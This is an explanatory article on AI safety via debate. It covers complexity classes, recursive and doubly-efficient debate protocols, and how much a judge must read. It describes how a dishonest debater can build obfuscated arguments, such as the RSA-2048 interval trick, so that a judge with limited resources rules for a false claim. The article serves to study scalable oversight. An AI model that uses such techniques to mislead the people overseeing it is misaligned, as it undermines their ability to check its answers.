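# Which questions AI debate can settle when the debaters have limited computing power

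## How debate works, and what changes when the debaters have limited computing power

AI safety debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and training rewards the system that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), based on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. If that is right, a system trained to win will learn to give true answers, including answers the judge could not have worked out alone.

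Whether a debate reaches the right answer depends partly on how much computing the debaters can do. The first mathematical guarantees assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Real AI systems have limits, which matter a great deal for some questions and hardly at all for others. By convention, Alice defends an answer and Bob challenges it.

### The game

Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. After training, people can use the system without running the debate, because its opening answer is all they need.

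*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Alice submits a large change to a program and Bob reviews it. Bob objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input and gets the right value. Bob picks one step of the trace, a call to a library function, and denies that the library behaves as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to look up a version number, which doesn't require understanding the rest of the change.

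That exchange left out almost everything relevant to the code. The full case for the change is a tree, with a branch for every function and every doubt about it, and the debate followed one path down. A single path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both sides chose their moves well. If Bob attacked the weakest point and Alice defended it successfully, the other points are presumably sound too. This is also why a debater who changes argument halfway loses. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob counters with Bali. Alice may not then switch to Hawaii, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska.

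### What a guarantee has to say

Proving anything about debate requires a model of the judge. Most of the later theory treats the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers a small yes-or-no question in one step. The model assumes that the answer is correct and that nobody can examine how the oracle reached it. This suits human judgement fairly well, since no formula settles whether a clause in a contract is acceptable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets the debaters query the oracle too, but counts only the judge's queries as human effort. In practice, a debater "queries" the oracle by using what it learned in training to predict what a person would say.

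A good protocol (a set of rules for the debate) has two properties. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true answer can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater defending a false answer can be beaten. A protocol needs both, because a judge could achieve soundness alone by always ruling against the debater defending the answer, or completeness alone by always ruling for that debater.

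The 2023 definition allows for chance. When Alice's answer is true, her honest strategy must win with some probability above one half against every possible Bob. When it is false, Bob's honest strategy must hold every possible Alice's chance of winning to some value below one half. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then makes errors rare. The definition also limits honest debaters to a feasible amount of computing but sets no limit for dishonest ones. "Feasible" usually means polynomial: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

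### Five classes of question

Complexity theory sorts questions by what is needed to answer or check them. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. This example can illustrate the first three classes.

P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. For example, a program can tell whether 300 listed users are all mutual friends by checking 44,850 pairs. NP is the class of questions in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, also called a witness, which is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether a network contains any group of 300 mutual friends is an NP question, and the list of their names is the certificate. Fortnow reports that nobody knows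 a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. In coNP, every "no" answer has a certificate. Whether a network has no group of 300 mutual friends is a coNP question, because a single such group proves that the answer is "no". If the answer is "yes", there is no obvious short way to show it.

MA (Merlin–Arthur) is like NP except that the checker may flip coins and may occasionally be wrong. For example, the question might be whether a long algebraic formula can be replaced by one half its length that always gives the same value. The certificate is the shorter formula, and the checker puts the same random numbers into both and compares the results. This works because two different polynomials disagree on most inputs, a fact known as the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) cites the lemma to explain why a randomized computer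 can quickly test whether a polynomial is zero. If the formulas have degree 100 and the checker draws each number from a million values, the chance that one test misses a difference is at most 1 in 10,000.

Finally, PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A program could play out every possible game, one after another, reusing the same memory each time, but it would have to play exponentially many games.

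PSPACE contains the other four classes and P lies inside all of them, but it is largely conjecture that the larger classes contain problems the smaller ones don't. Nobody has proved even that NP is larger than P. Fortnow, writing on December 3, 2026, believes that it is but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. So "infeasible" here generally means infeasible by any known method.

### The 2018 result

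Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, this judge can answer questions in P. If one AI system can give it a certificate, it can answer questions in NP. If Bob can reply to what Alice says, it can answer questions of the form "is there a statement that survives every objection?", and each further exchange adds another layer of statements and objections to the questions it can answer. With polynomially many statements, it can answer all questions in PSPACE. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

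The proof takes two lines, because a textbook theorem already says that every question x in PSPACE can be rewritten in this form:

∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … J(x, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …) = 1

The formula is true exactly when Alice can make a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a second, and so on, until the judge J says yes. Debate turns this formula into a game. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true (completeness), and Bob has one if it is false (soundness).

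*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that when the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge needs to read at most a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For a computation with about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob uses 20 bits to name one that he says is wrong, and the judge reads those bits plus three of Alice's values.

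The debaters' task is much harder than the judge's. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 2^n. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob chooses again, and for n = 200 a single number is left after 200 halvings. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and then check whether that number is prime, which is easy. But Alice needs to know the true total at the start, and Bob needs to know which half is wrong at every step. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^30 for n = 200. A machine doing 10^18 steps a second would need 40,000 years. The theorem is right about who would win this debate, but neither debater can do the computation needed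 to play.

The 2018 paper called its complexity results analogies and said that no practical system can play optimally. Near-optimal play was possible in its one experiment because the game was so small. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six of its pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate in which the lying side had to commit to its lie in advance. A game had only six moves, fewer than most arguments that people care about, so the debaters could run 10,000 trial continuations before each move.

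Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, but Barnes and Christiano concluded in *Debate update* that if the debaters are in P, people can trust only conclusions in MA. One explanation uses a checker that takes Alice's entire strategy, written as a program, as its certificate. The checker runs that program against Bob's honest program and determines who wins. If Alice's answer is true, some program of hers will usually win, and if it is false, none will. This is an MA check, so debate between efficient players cannot settle questions outside MA or, if the judge is an oracle, outside the version of MA whose checker can consult the judge.

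MA is still a very large class, and an argument can run to billions of steps and still have a proof that counts as checkable in complexity theory. Within MA, debate might still allow a judge to check an argument with much less computation.

### Recursive debate and where it breaks

The natural way to get the saving is recursion. In its naive form the protocol goes like this:

1. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims that together imply it, and asserts every one.
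2. Bob picks a subclaim that he says is false.
3. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the two repeat the process until they have gone down d levels.
4. The judge rules on the last subclaim, which is by now small enough to decide directly.

Such a division of a question into subquestions is called a decomposition, with width q and depth d. Any computation can be decomposed by repeatedly halving its transcript, the step-by-step record. A transcript is correct exactly when both halves are correct, and twenty halvings reduce a million steps to one.

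A tree of width 10 and depth 6 has a million leaves, but the debaters follow only six steps, Alice writes out 60 subclaims, and the judge rules on one. In general, for width q and depth d, the debaters follow d steps, while an exhaustive check would read q^d leaves. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a two-level case closer to how an AI system might work. Suppose the system reaches an answer in t steps by using shortcuts that people cannot judge, and justifying each shortcut in human terms takes another t steps. The full human-readable argument then has t² steps, but Alice has to write only 2t, t for her own reasoning and t to justify the one shortcut that Bob disputes. For t = 1,000, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million.

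The outcome now depends on Bob's choices. Suppose Alice's claim is false because exactly one of the million leaves is false. Then one of the ten subclaims at each level is false, and Bob has to pick it six times in a row. If he can tell which it is, he wins every time. If he picks correctly nine times in ten, he wins about 53% of debates at depth 6 and only 12% at depth 20. If he guesses at random, he wins one debate in a million at depth 6. To defend a true claim, Alice must know enough to correctly decompose whichever subclaim Bob picks.

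An obfuscated argument is a false argument in which both debaters know there is an error but neither can find it with feasible effort. Bob can be sure a claim is false without knowing where the mistake is, just as a quick test can prove that a large number has a factor without revealing one. Barnes and Christiano ran into this difficulty when people debated physics problems. Alice can produce an obfuscated argument by splitting an easy question into hard subquestions. Bob then has to name a subclaim, and he will almost always name a true one and lose.

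If Bob could win by saying that the argument contains an error he cannot find, a dishonest Bob could defeat a long argument that is true. Barnes and Christiano saw no general way for the judge to tell such an argument from a false one, because every step the judge inspects in the true argument is right, and so is nearly every step in the false one. The judge therefore gives up completeness by believing Bob or soundness by believing Alice.

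The protocols that avoid this problem do so by accepting fewer arguments. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped recursion and had the debaters write out the whole argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) kept recursion, but only for arguments that still hold when their subclaims contain small errors. Both restrictions exclude some true claims, so we need to know for which questions an honest debater with a feasible amount of computing can still win.

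## A literature review whose every step can be written down

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and hands an AI system a plan for reviewing the published studies. The plan in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* goes roughly like this:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Keep the randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and drop any study with a clear methodological flaw.
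3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Use meta-regression to look for the sources of those differences.

Most steps in the plan are mechanical. A program can do the statistics, and anyone can see whether a trial lasted six weeks. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of opinion, so a person has to decide. In the theory, the plan is a program M, the literature is its input, and each decision by a person is one query to the judge. If the plan takes T steps and any of them may be a query, checking a finished review by hand could take T human judgements.

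Spot checks are a poor substitute. If one step in a million is wrong, a person who checks 100 random steps has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. The post gives an example of how much a small passage can matter. Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, drafted state laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and the politicians who sponsored and passed the laws didn't notice.

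### One disputed step

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater and the judge both have a limited amount of work to do. The simplest version assumes a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question:

1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including her prediction of the judge's answer to each query. Her last entry is her answer to the whole question, say "yes".
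2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, using at most one query. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

In the caffeine review, Bob might object that Alice dropped trial 212 for a flaw it doesn't have. The judge reads the passage Alice quoted from the trial and decides, and nobody has to look at the other trials or the regression.

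Completeness is immediate. If the true answer is "yes", Alice follows the plan correctly, and whichever step Bob names will pass the check.

For soundness, suppose the true answer is "no" but Alice's transcript ends in "yes". Bob carries out the plan himself and compares the two transcripts. They differ in the last entry, so there is a first entry where they differ. Everything before it is correct, so Alice's entry cannot follow from the entries it depends on, and the judge rejects it even if all her later reasoning is correct.

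Obfuscated arguments are impossible here because Bob can redo the whole computation with the same amount of computing that Alice used. Each honest debater needs on the order of T log T operations, where the log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in a long record. The judge needs time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a query. The number of human judgements does not depend on T.

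This protocol depends on what the paper calls cross-examination, in which the judge may read selected parts of the record and the debaters may question separate copies of each other that cannot communicate. This is easy to arrange with language models, because a separate copy is the same model with the earlier debate removed from its context. In the paper's version without cross-examination, Alice states the full contents of the program's memory at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they keep halving until a single step remains. Bob can always tell which half is wrong by rerunning it. The judge has to read roughly log T of these memory states, so this version keeps the judge's work small only for plans that need little memory.

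Competition between two debaters makes efficient checking possible where the main methods for checking a single untrusted prover fail. One such method comes from the PCP theorem, which shows that a prover can encode the solution to any NP problem so that reading three randomly chosen bits is a meaningful check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems of this kind become false once the computation can consult a black box, and human judgement is a black box in this model.

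The protocol requires the honest debater to predict the judge exactly. In the 2024 conference version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can simulate human judgements accurately, but not that they will report them honestly. If Alice's predictions are right only 99.99% of the time and the plan makes a million queries, her honest transcript will contain about 100 entries that the judge would reject, and Bob can defeat a true answer by finding one of them. The 2023 paper leaves open whether approximately correct predictions could be enough.

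People are needed only during training, when they answer the judge's queries. After that, in this scheme, the two systems still debate, but nobody has to answer queries, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. If the researcher had supplied only the question, Alice's own plan and her justification of it would serve as the certificate, which the debaters could check with the same protocol.

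### A judge whose answers vary

If 100 people were asked whether a trial has a clear flaw, perhaps 75 would say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extended the protocol to a judge who answers each query "yes" with some fixed probability, independently each time. This makes the outcome of the plan random too, so the correct answer is "yes" if the plan would end in "yes" more than two thirds of the time, and "no" if it would end in "yes" less than one third of the time.

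Alice can no longer just write down the judge's answer, because there isn't a single one. If she could choose freely among the possible answers, she could pick whichever suited her at every step. Instead, the debaters produce each entry together:

1. Alice states the probability p that the entry is "yes", given the entries it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop the whole-number part.
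3. If the result is at most p, the entry is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
4. Bob accepts the step or stops the debate to dispute p.

Suppose Alice gives trial 212 a 0.75 chance of being judged flawed. She contributes 0.62 and Bob contributes 0.71. The sum is 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. Because 0.33 is below 0.75, the trial is recorded as "flawed" and excluded. The number left over is uniformly random as long as one of the two contributions is uniformly random and independent of the other, so neither debater can steer the review alone.

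If Bob disputes Alice's figure of 0.75, the judge puts the question to many raters, and Alice loses if the share who see a flaw is too far from her figure. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

The difficulty is that small errors can add up. Alice might shade each of a million probabilities by one part in a million, which nobody could detect but which could be enough to change the answer. The theorem therefore applies to plans that are K-Lipschitz. Write O for the judge and O′ for any other judge, who may give slightly different probabilities. The plan M is K-Lipschitz if, for every input x,

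|P[M with O says yes on x] − P[M with O′ says yes on x]| ≤ K · max over queries z of |P[O(z) = yes] − P[O′(z) = yes]|

So if the raters' probabilities shift by at most one percentage point on every question, the plan's chance of ending in "yes" shifts by at most K points.

A plan that picks one trial at random and returns a rater's verdict on it has K = 1, however many trials there are. A plan that returns "yes" only if the raters approve all of 1,000 trials is far more sensitive. If every trial is certain to pass, the chance of a "yes" is 100%, but if each passes with probability 99.9%, it falls to 37%. Changing each trial's probability by 0.1 percentage points changes the chance of a "yes" by 63 points, so K is at least 630.

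Every plan with T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T. But the judge's work grows with K², so the debate saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, which is about 32 for 1,000 queries. This effectively excludes long chains of uncertain judgements in which every judgement has to hold. Debate could handle the same chain if the judge always gave the same answer to the same question. Debate would work well for a caffeine review whose conclusion rests on the bulk of the trials, and poorly for one with hundreds of doubtful trials, any of which could overturn the conclusion.

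The proof sets d = 150K, rounded up. Bob estimates every probability himself from simulated answers and objects if Alice's figure differs from his estimate by 1/(2d) or more. Any figure he accepts is therefore almost certainly within 1/d of the true probability. A debate that runs to the end then amounts to following the plan honestly with a slightly different judge, and the Lipschitz condition limits the effect on the outcome to K/d, which is at most 1/150.

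Allowing for sampling errors as well, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5. The majority verdict of 101 debates would then be correct about 98% of the time.

The debate requires very large samples. When Bob objects, the judge needs 192d² ln 100 answers to the disputed question. For K = 1 this is about 20 million, enough to test Alice's figure to within a sixth of a percentage point. Each honest debater must simulate 192d² ln(100T) answers per query, where T is the number of queries. With a million queries, that is about 80 million answers per query, or 80 trillion in the whole debate.

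As the theorem guarantees, the number of answers the judge needs doesn't depend on T, but asking 20 million people about one caffeine trial is impractical. The proof uses more answers than it needs. With d = 15 in place of 150, the same argument still gives an honest Alice at least a 57% chance and a dishonest one at most 46%, and the judge needs about 200,000 answers. A reward model, which is a network trained to imitate human raters, could supply that many. However, its mistakes would be systematic, and the theorem covers only random variation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list handling a judge who is wrong on some subset of queries as an open problem.

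We can trust the theorem because *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof covers both the correctness of the protocol and the number of queries each party makes. It differs from the original paper in small ways. For example, the random numbers come from an outside source, and only queries count as computing time.

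The costs of the protocols compare as follows, where S is the memory the plan needs:

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | unlimited | polynomial | polynomial in T |
| Halving, without cross-examination | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full transcript, consistent judge | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Full transcript, varying judge | K² T log T | K² + l log T | proportional to K² |

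### How much of the record the judge has to read

A judge who makes only one decision still has to find the right place in the record. In 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a measure of this work, debate query complexity (DQC). For a yes-or-no question f about an n-bit input, DQC(f) is the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages combined, for some debate to always give the right answer. The messages can be any length.

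If a circuit with a given number of logic gates computes f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3

This is where the 23 bits for a million gates came from. The debate is the caffeine protocol with gates in place of steps, and doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

The more general theorem is that the questions with DQC(f) = O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added hint of polynomial length that can depend only on the input's length. So if an efficient judge can settle a question by reading an entire debate, another judge can settle it by reading O(log n) bits.

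The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's computation. The debaters first hold the ordinary debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the computation the original judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob names a gate she got wrong. If the computation has n³ gates and n is 1,000, there are a billion gates and the new judge reads 33 bits.

Conversely, a judge who reads only O(log n) bits can read from only polynomially many positions across all possible debates. The debate therefore needs only polynomial length, and a lookup table of polynomial size can replace the judge.

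The bound leaves little room for improvement. If the answer can depend on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit input. A judge who chooses bits at random and accepts an error rate of one third can read at most three fewer bits. Proving that a question in P needs even log₂ n + 6 bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because it would show that the question requires circuits with at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues could cite was about 5n.

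These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper lists limited debaters as an open problem. The circuit bound barely depends on this assumption. Alice and Bob only have to evaluate the circuit, so if it has a million gates, ordinary computers can play both parts. The PSPACE theorem depends on it more, because the debaters must play the original debate skilfully before Alice starts on the judge's computation. In the debate about counting primes, Alice has to state the total at the beginning, and having the judge read fewer bits at the end would not help her find it. The circuits consist entirely of logic gates, so they cannot include a person's opinion about a caffeine trial. The paper also leaves open how to add human judgements to the count.

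### The cost of writing everything out

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could assess, although the judge will look at only one of them. For the large software change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance.

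Arguing for the caffeine review in steps that people can judge takes little extra computation, because the plan already consists of steps they can follow. It takes much more when the AI system reaches its conclusions in some other way. Suppose the system has read so many papers that it recognizes an unreliable trial almost at once. It needs t steps to finish the review, but an argument that people can judge needs T steps, and T may be far larger than t.

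*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to expect that T is at most polynomial in t. The extended Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so translating from one to the other should also cause at most a polynomial slowdown.

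But a polynomial can be very large. If t is 1,000 and T is t², Alice writes a million steps, which is feasible. If T is t⁴, she writes a trillion. The post mentions n^100, and 1,000 to the power of 100 is 10^300, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It also describes a less extreme case, in which T is about the size of the system's training data. Training condensed that data into a quick rule of thumb, and to justify the rule Alice would in effect have to go through the data again, so a guarantee that she needs only about T log T operations is useless.

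To study this gap, the post adds a second oracle to the model. H is still human judgement, and the new oracle, D, is the debater's own heuristic. Each returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". D can answer every question H can, and some others. For instance, a rater can tell whether a passage describes random assignment, while D might also be able to tell whether a trial's data look fabricated.

The model also assumes that a program using only H can reproduce any of D's answers, with an amount of computation c that depends on the length of the question. For the fabricated data, the program might check hundreds of reported averages against the sample sizes and compare the spread of results with that of similar trials.

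The two-level recursion described earlier lets Alice use D's answers freely in her transcript. She then uses only H to justify the one answer that Bob disputes, and the judge checks one step of that justification. The saving grows quickly with more layers. Suppose each heuristic in a series can be justified in t steps using the one below it, with human judgement at the bottom. With k layers, the recursive debate takes about kt steps, while the full argument takes t^k. For t = 1,000 and k = 4, that is 4,000 steps compared with a trillion. At a million steps a second, Alice would need four milliseconds for the debate and more than eleven days for the full argument.

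The saving depends on Bob being able to tell which of D's supposed answers is false without expanding them all. He can't do that if Alice builds her transcript from questions to which D's real answer is "don't know".

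## Does this number have a factor? Claims that something exists and claims that nothing does

Alice can use many questions about the factors of large numbers for this. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that its makers kept secret. Nobody knows how to find those primes with a feasible amount of computing, but anyone who has one of them can confirm that it is a factor with a single division.

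An existential claim is a claim that something with a given property exists, such as "8,633 has a factor" (other than 1 and itself). Alice can prove this by naming 89, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. A universal claim is a claim that everything has some property, or that no exception exists, such as "97 has no factor". Alice has no factor to name in this case, so she needs another kind of argument.

### Debate with a witness

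In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues added one step to the full-transcript protocol for claims that something exists. The person asking the question supplies a program M that checks proposed witnesses and may consult the judge. Alice first states a witness, and the debate then continues as in the caffeine review, with a transcript of M checking that witness.

Suppose the question is whether any combination of clauses in a 400-clause contract lets the supplier cancel without paying. Alice cites clauses 12, 87 and 301 and explains how they work together. Bob objects that a price rise isn't a "material change" under clause 87, and the judge rules on that point. The contract has more than ten million combinations of three clauses, but nobody needs to look at the others.

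If no witness exists, M rejects whatever Alice proposes, so a transcript that ends in "yes" must contain a wrong step. Bob finds that step by running M on Alice's proposed witness, without having to search for a witness himself.

The extra step requires no additional human judgements.

### When nobody shows a witness

The theorem assumes that Alice already has a witness and doesn't cover how she found it. If she has none, Bob wins and the debate returns "no". The burden of proof is on whoever claims that something exists, so the debate gives the wrong answer when a witness exists but nobody can find it.

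RSA-2048 is a good test of this rule. Each of its two prime factors must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, because a large number ending in any other digit is divisible by 2 or 5. Suppose people hold four debates, one for each of these digits, on whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor ending in that digit. Alice cannot name a factor in any of them, so all four debates return "no", and at least one of those answers is false.

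Reversing the claim doesn't help if the debater who says a factor exists still has to name it. Alice could claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor ending in 3, and she would win because Bob can't find one. She would also win with the same claim about 1, 7 or 9, even though every prime factor of RSA-2048 ends in one of these four digits. A "no" from such a debate means only that nobody named a factor. For a more reliable "no", Alice would have to give an argument that no such factor exists.

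### The factoring trick

The obvious way to argue that something doesn't exist is to divide up the places it could be and deny that it is in any of them. Suppose Alice falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. A number with a factor always has one no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. So she divides the numbers from 2 to 92 into seven intervals of 13 and says that none of them contains a factor.

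Six of Alice's seven claims are true. Bob picks the interval from 80 to 92, and Alice denies that any of those 13 numbers is a factor. Bob then picks 89, and the judge does the division. Bob wins because he can try all 91 candidates in advance.

Bob can also find out that Alice is wrong without trying any of them. By a theorem of Fermat, if n is an odd prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 isn't prime. This calculation takes only 13 squarings and a few doublings, and the result gives no obvious hint of what the factor is. A few composite numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), pass this test. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their 2026 version of the example, catches them.

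Now suppose Alice makes the same claim about RSA-2048, whose square root is about 1.6 × 10^308. She divides the range up to the square root into ten intervals, then divides the interval Bob picks into ten more, and so on. After about 309 rounds, a single number is left, and Alice has written only about 3,090 claims. As long as Bob has picked correctly so far, exactly one of the ten claims in each round is false.

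Bob's test takes about 2,000 squarings, a fraction of a second on a laptop, and shows that one of the ten claims is false. But if he could reliably tell which one, his 309 choices would narrow the range down to the factor, and he would have factored RSA-2048. If he guesses, he has one chance in 10^309 of choosing correctly every time. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she can debate without knowing.

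Nobody knows a polynomial-time method of factoring for ordinary computers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. According to Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), the proof changes "nothing at all" for cryptography.

Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048 as a simple illustration of obfuscated arguments but doubted that it would cause trouble in a real debate. In their version, the honest debater argues that a primality test shows the number is composite and gives a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest debater can answer that some step in this proof must be wrong, though nobody can say which. The honest debater says the same about the intervals. But the honest proof is much shorter, and a reader of their post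 asked why the judge couldn't check all of it.

Debate with a witness makes even that unnecessary. Bob can make an existential claim that RSA-2048 fails the Miller–Rabin test for some base. The base is his witness, the 2,000 squarings are his transcript, and Alice has to name a step he got wrong. The debate can therefore establish that RSA-2048 has a factor even though nobody can name one.

So the result depends on whose argument the debaters examine. The wrong side almost certainly wins if Bob has to find the false interval in Alice's argument, but the right side wins if he may present his own witness. The trick is still dangerous when the honest debater has no short argument to present. For these cases, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test Alice on similar questions that he made himself and can therefore answer.

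### Universal claims that have short certificates

An argument that lists intervals fails if even one entry is false. But many universal claims have a certificate that doesn't list the candidates.

Alice can prove that no route from a station to a hospital takes less than 31 minutes without checking every route. If the two are at opposite corners of a grid of 30 by 30 junctions, there are more than 10^16 direct routes between them. Alice instead labels each junction with its shortest driving time from the station, so the station's label is 0 and the hospital's is 31. The checker confirms that on each of the 1,740 streets, the labels at the two ends differ by no more than the driving time between them. The label therefore can't rise along a route by more than the route's driving time, and since it rises by 31 between the station and the hospital, every route takes at least 31 minutes.

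Linear programs, which are systems of linear inequalities with a quantity to maximize or minimize, have similar certificates. Suppose a factory makes x tonnes of one product and y tonnes of another. It has 120 hours of labor and 160 hours of machine time:

2x + y ≤ 120
x + 3y ≤ 160

Alice says that no plan can produce 100 tonnes in total. Her certificate is the pair of multipliers 2 and 1. Adding twice the first line to the second gives 5x + 5y ≤ 400, so none of the infinitely many possible plans can produce more than 80 tonnes. Farkas's lemma guarantees that every system of linear inequalities without a solution has a certificate of this kind, and a computer can find one in polynomial time.

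Primes have short certificates too, as Vaughan Pratt discovered in 1974. For 97, the certificate consists of the number 5 together with 2 and 3, the primes that divide 96. The checker divides three powers of 5 by 97:

- 5^96 leaves a remainder of 1.
- 5^(96/2) leaves a remainder of 96.
- 5^(96/3) leaves a remainder of 35.

Only the first remainder is 1, so the powers of 5 give 96 different remainders before they repeat. If 97 had a factor, multiples of that factor could not be among these remainders, so there would be fewer than 96 of them. A certificate for a larger prime n also contains certificates for the primes that divide n − 1, and for the primes needed in those certificates, but its total length stays polynomial.

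Factoring n − 1 may be hard, so Alice might not be able to find Pratt's certificate. But PrimePages' *Finding primes & proving primality* describes a randomized polynomial-time method by Adleman and Huang that always produces a certificate of primality. In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time test, so the debaters can settle the question without a certificate.

Miller's deterministic test from 1975 is simpler. According to PrimePages' *Miller's test*, trying every base up to 2(log n)² is enough, which is about four million bases for a number the size of RSA-2048. The test no longer depends on an unproved hypothesis, because *Miller's Primality Test* (Lenstra, 1979) showed that it needs the generalized Riemann hypothesis only for functions that the 2026 proof covers.

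A formal proof can also certify that a program never fails. Suppose a function must find the midpoint of two 64-bit whole numbers, lo and hi, where lo is no larger than hi. If the function adds them and halves the sum, the sum may be too large for 64 bits. The formula lo + (hi − lo)/2 avoids this, because adding half the difference to lo never gives more than hi. This argument covers about 10^38 pairs of inputs, and a computer can check a formal version of it.

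The Riemann hypothesis is the universal claim that none of the infinitely many "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function lies off a particular line. The 2026 proof is in Lean and was about 17 million lines long when it appeared. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a version posted five days later with about 76,000 lines, which six proof-checking programs accepted in a five-hour run. A computer can check every line, so people only have to judge whether the five theorems written in Lean state what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

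### Formulas without a solution

For other universal claims, no short certificates are known in general. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "exam A is on Monday, or exam B is not on Tuesday, or exam C is on Friday". A timetable that satisfies every condition is a witness. With 300 variables, the claim that no timetable works covers 2^300 possibilities, or roughly 2 × 10^90.

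Some formulas are easy to show unsolvable, for example when two conditions directly contradict each other. But nobody knows a kind of certificate that stays short for every formula without a solution, and if one existed, NP would equal coNP. P versus NP is still open as of December 2026, so 3-SAT may have a polynomial-time algorithm, and the record of its run would then serve as the certificate.

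The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, with an algorithm that counts the solutions. If the count is zero, the record of the run proves that there are no solutions.

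Such a record is subexponential in length, which can still be much longer than polynomial. It is also no help in practice so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so it would not change a debate between feasible debaters about an exam timetable.

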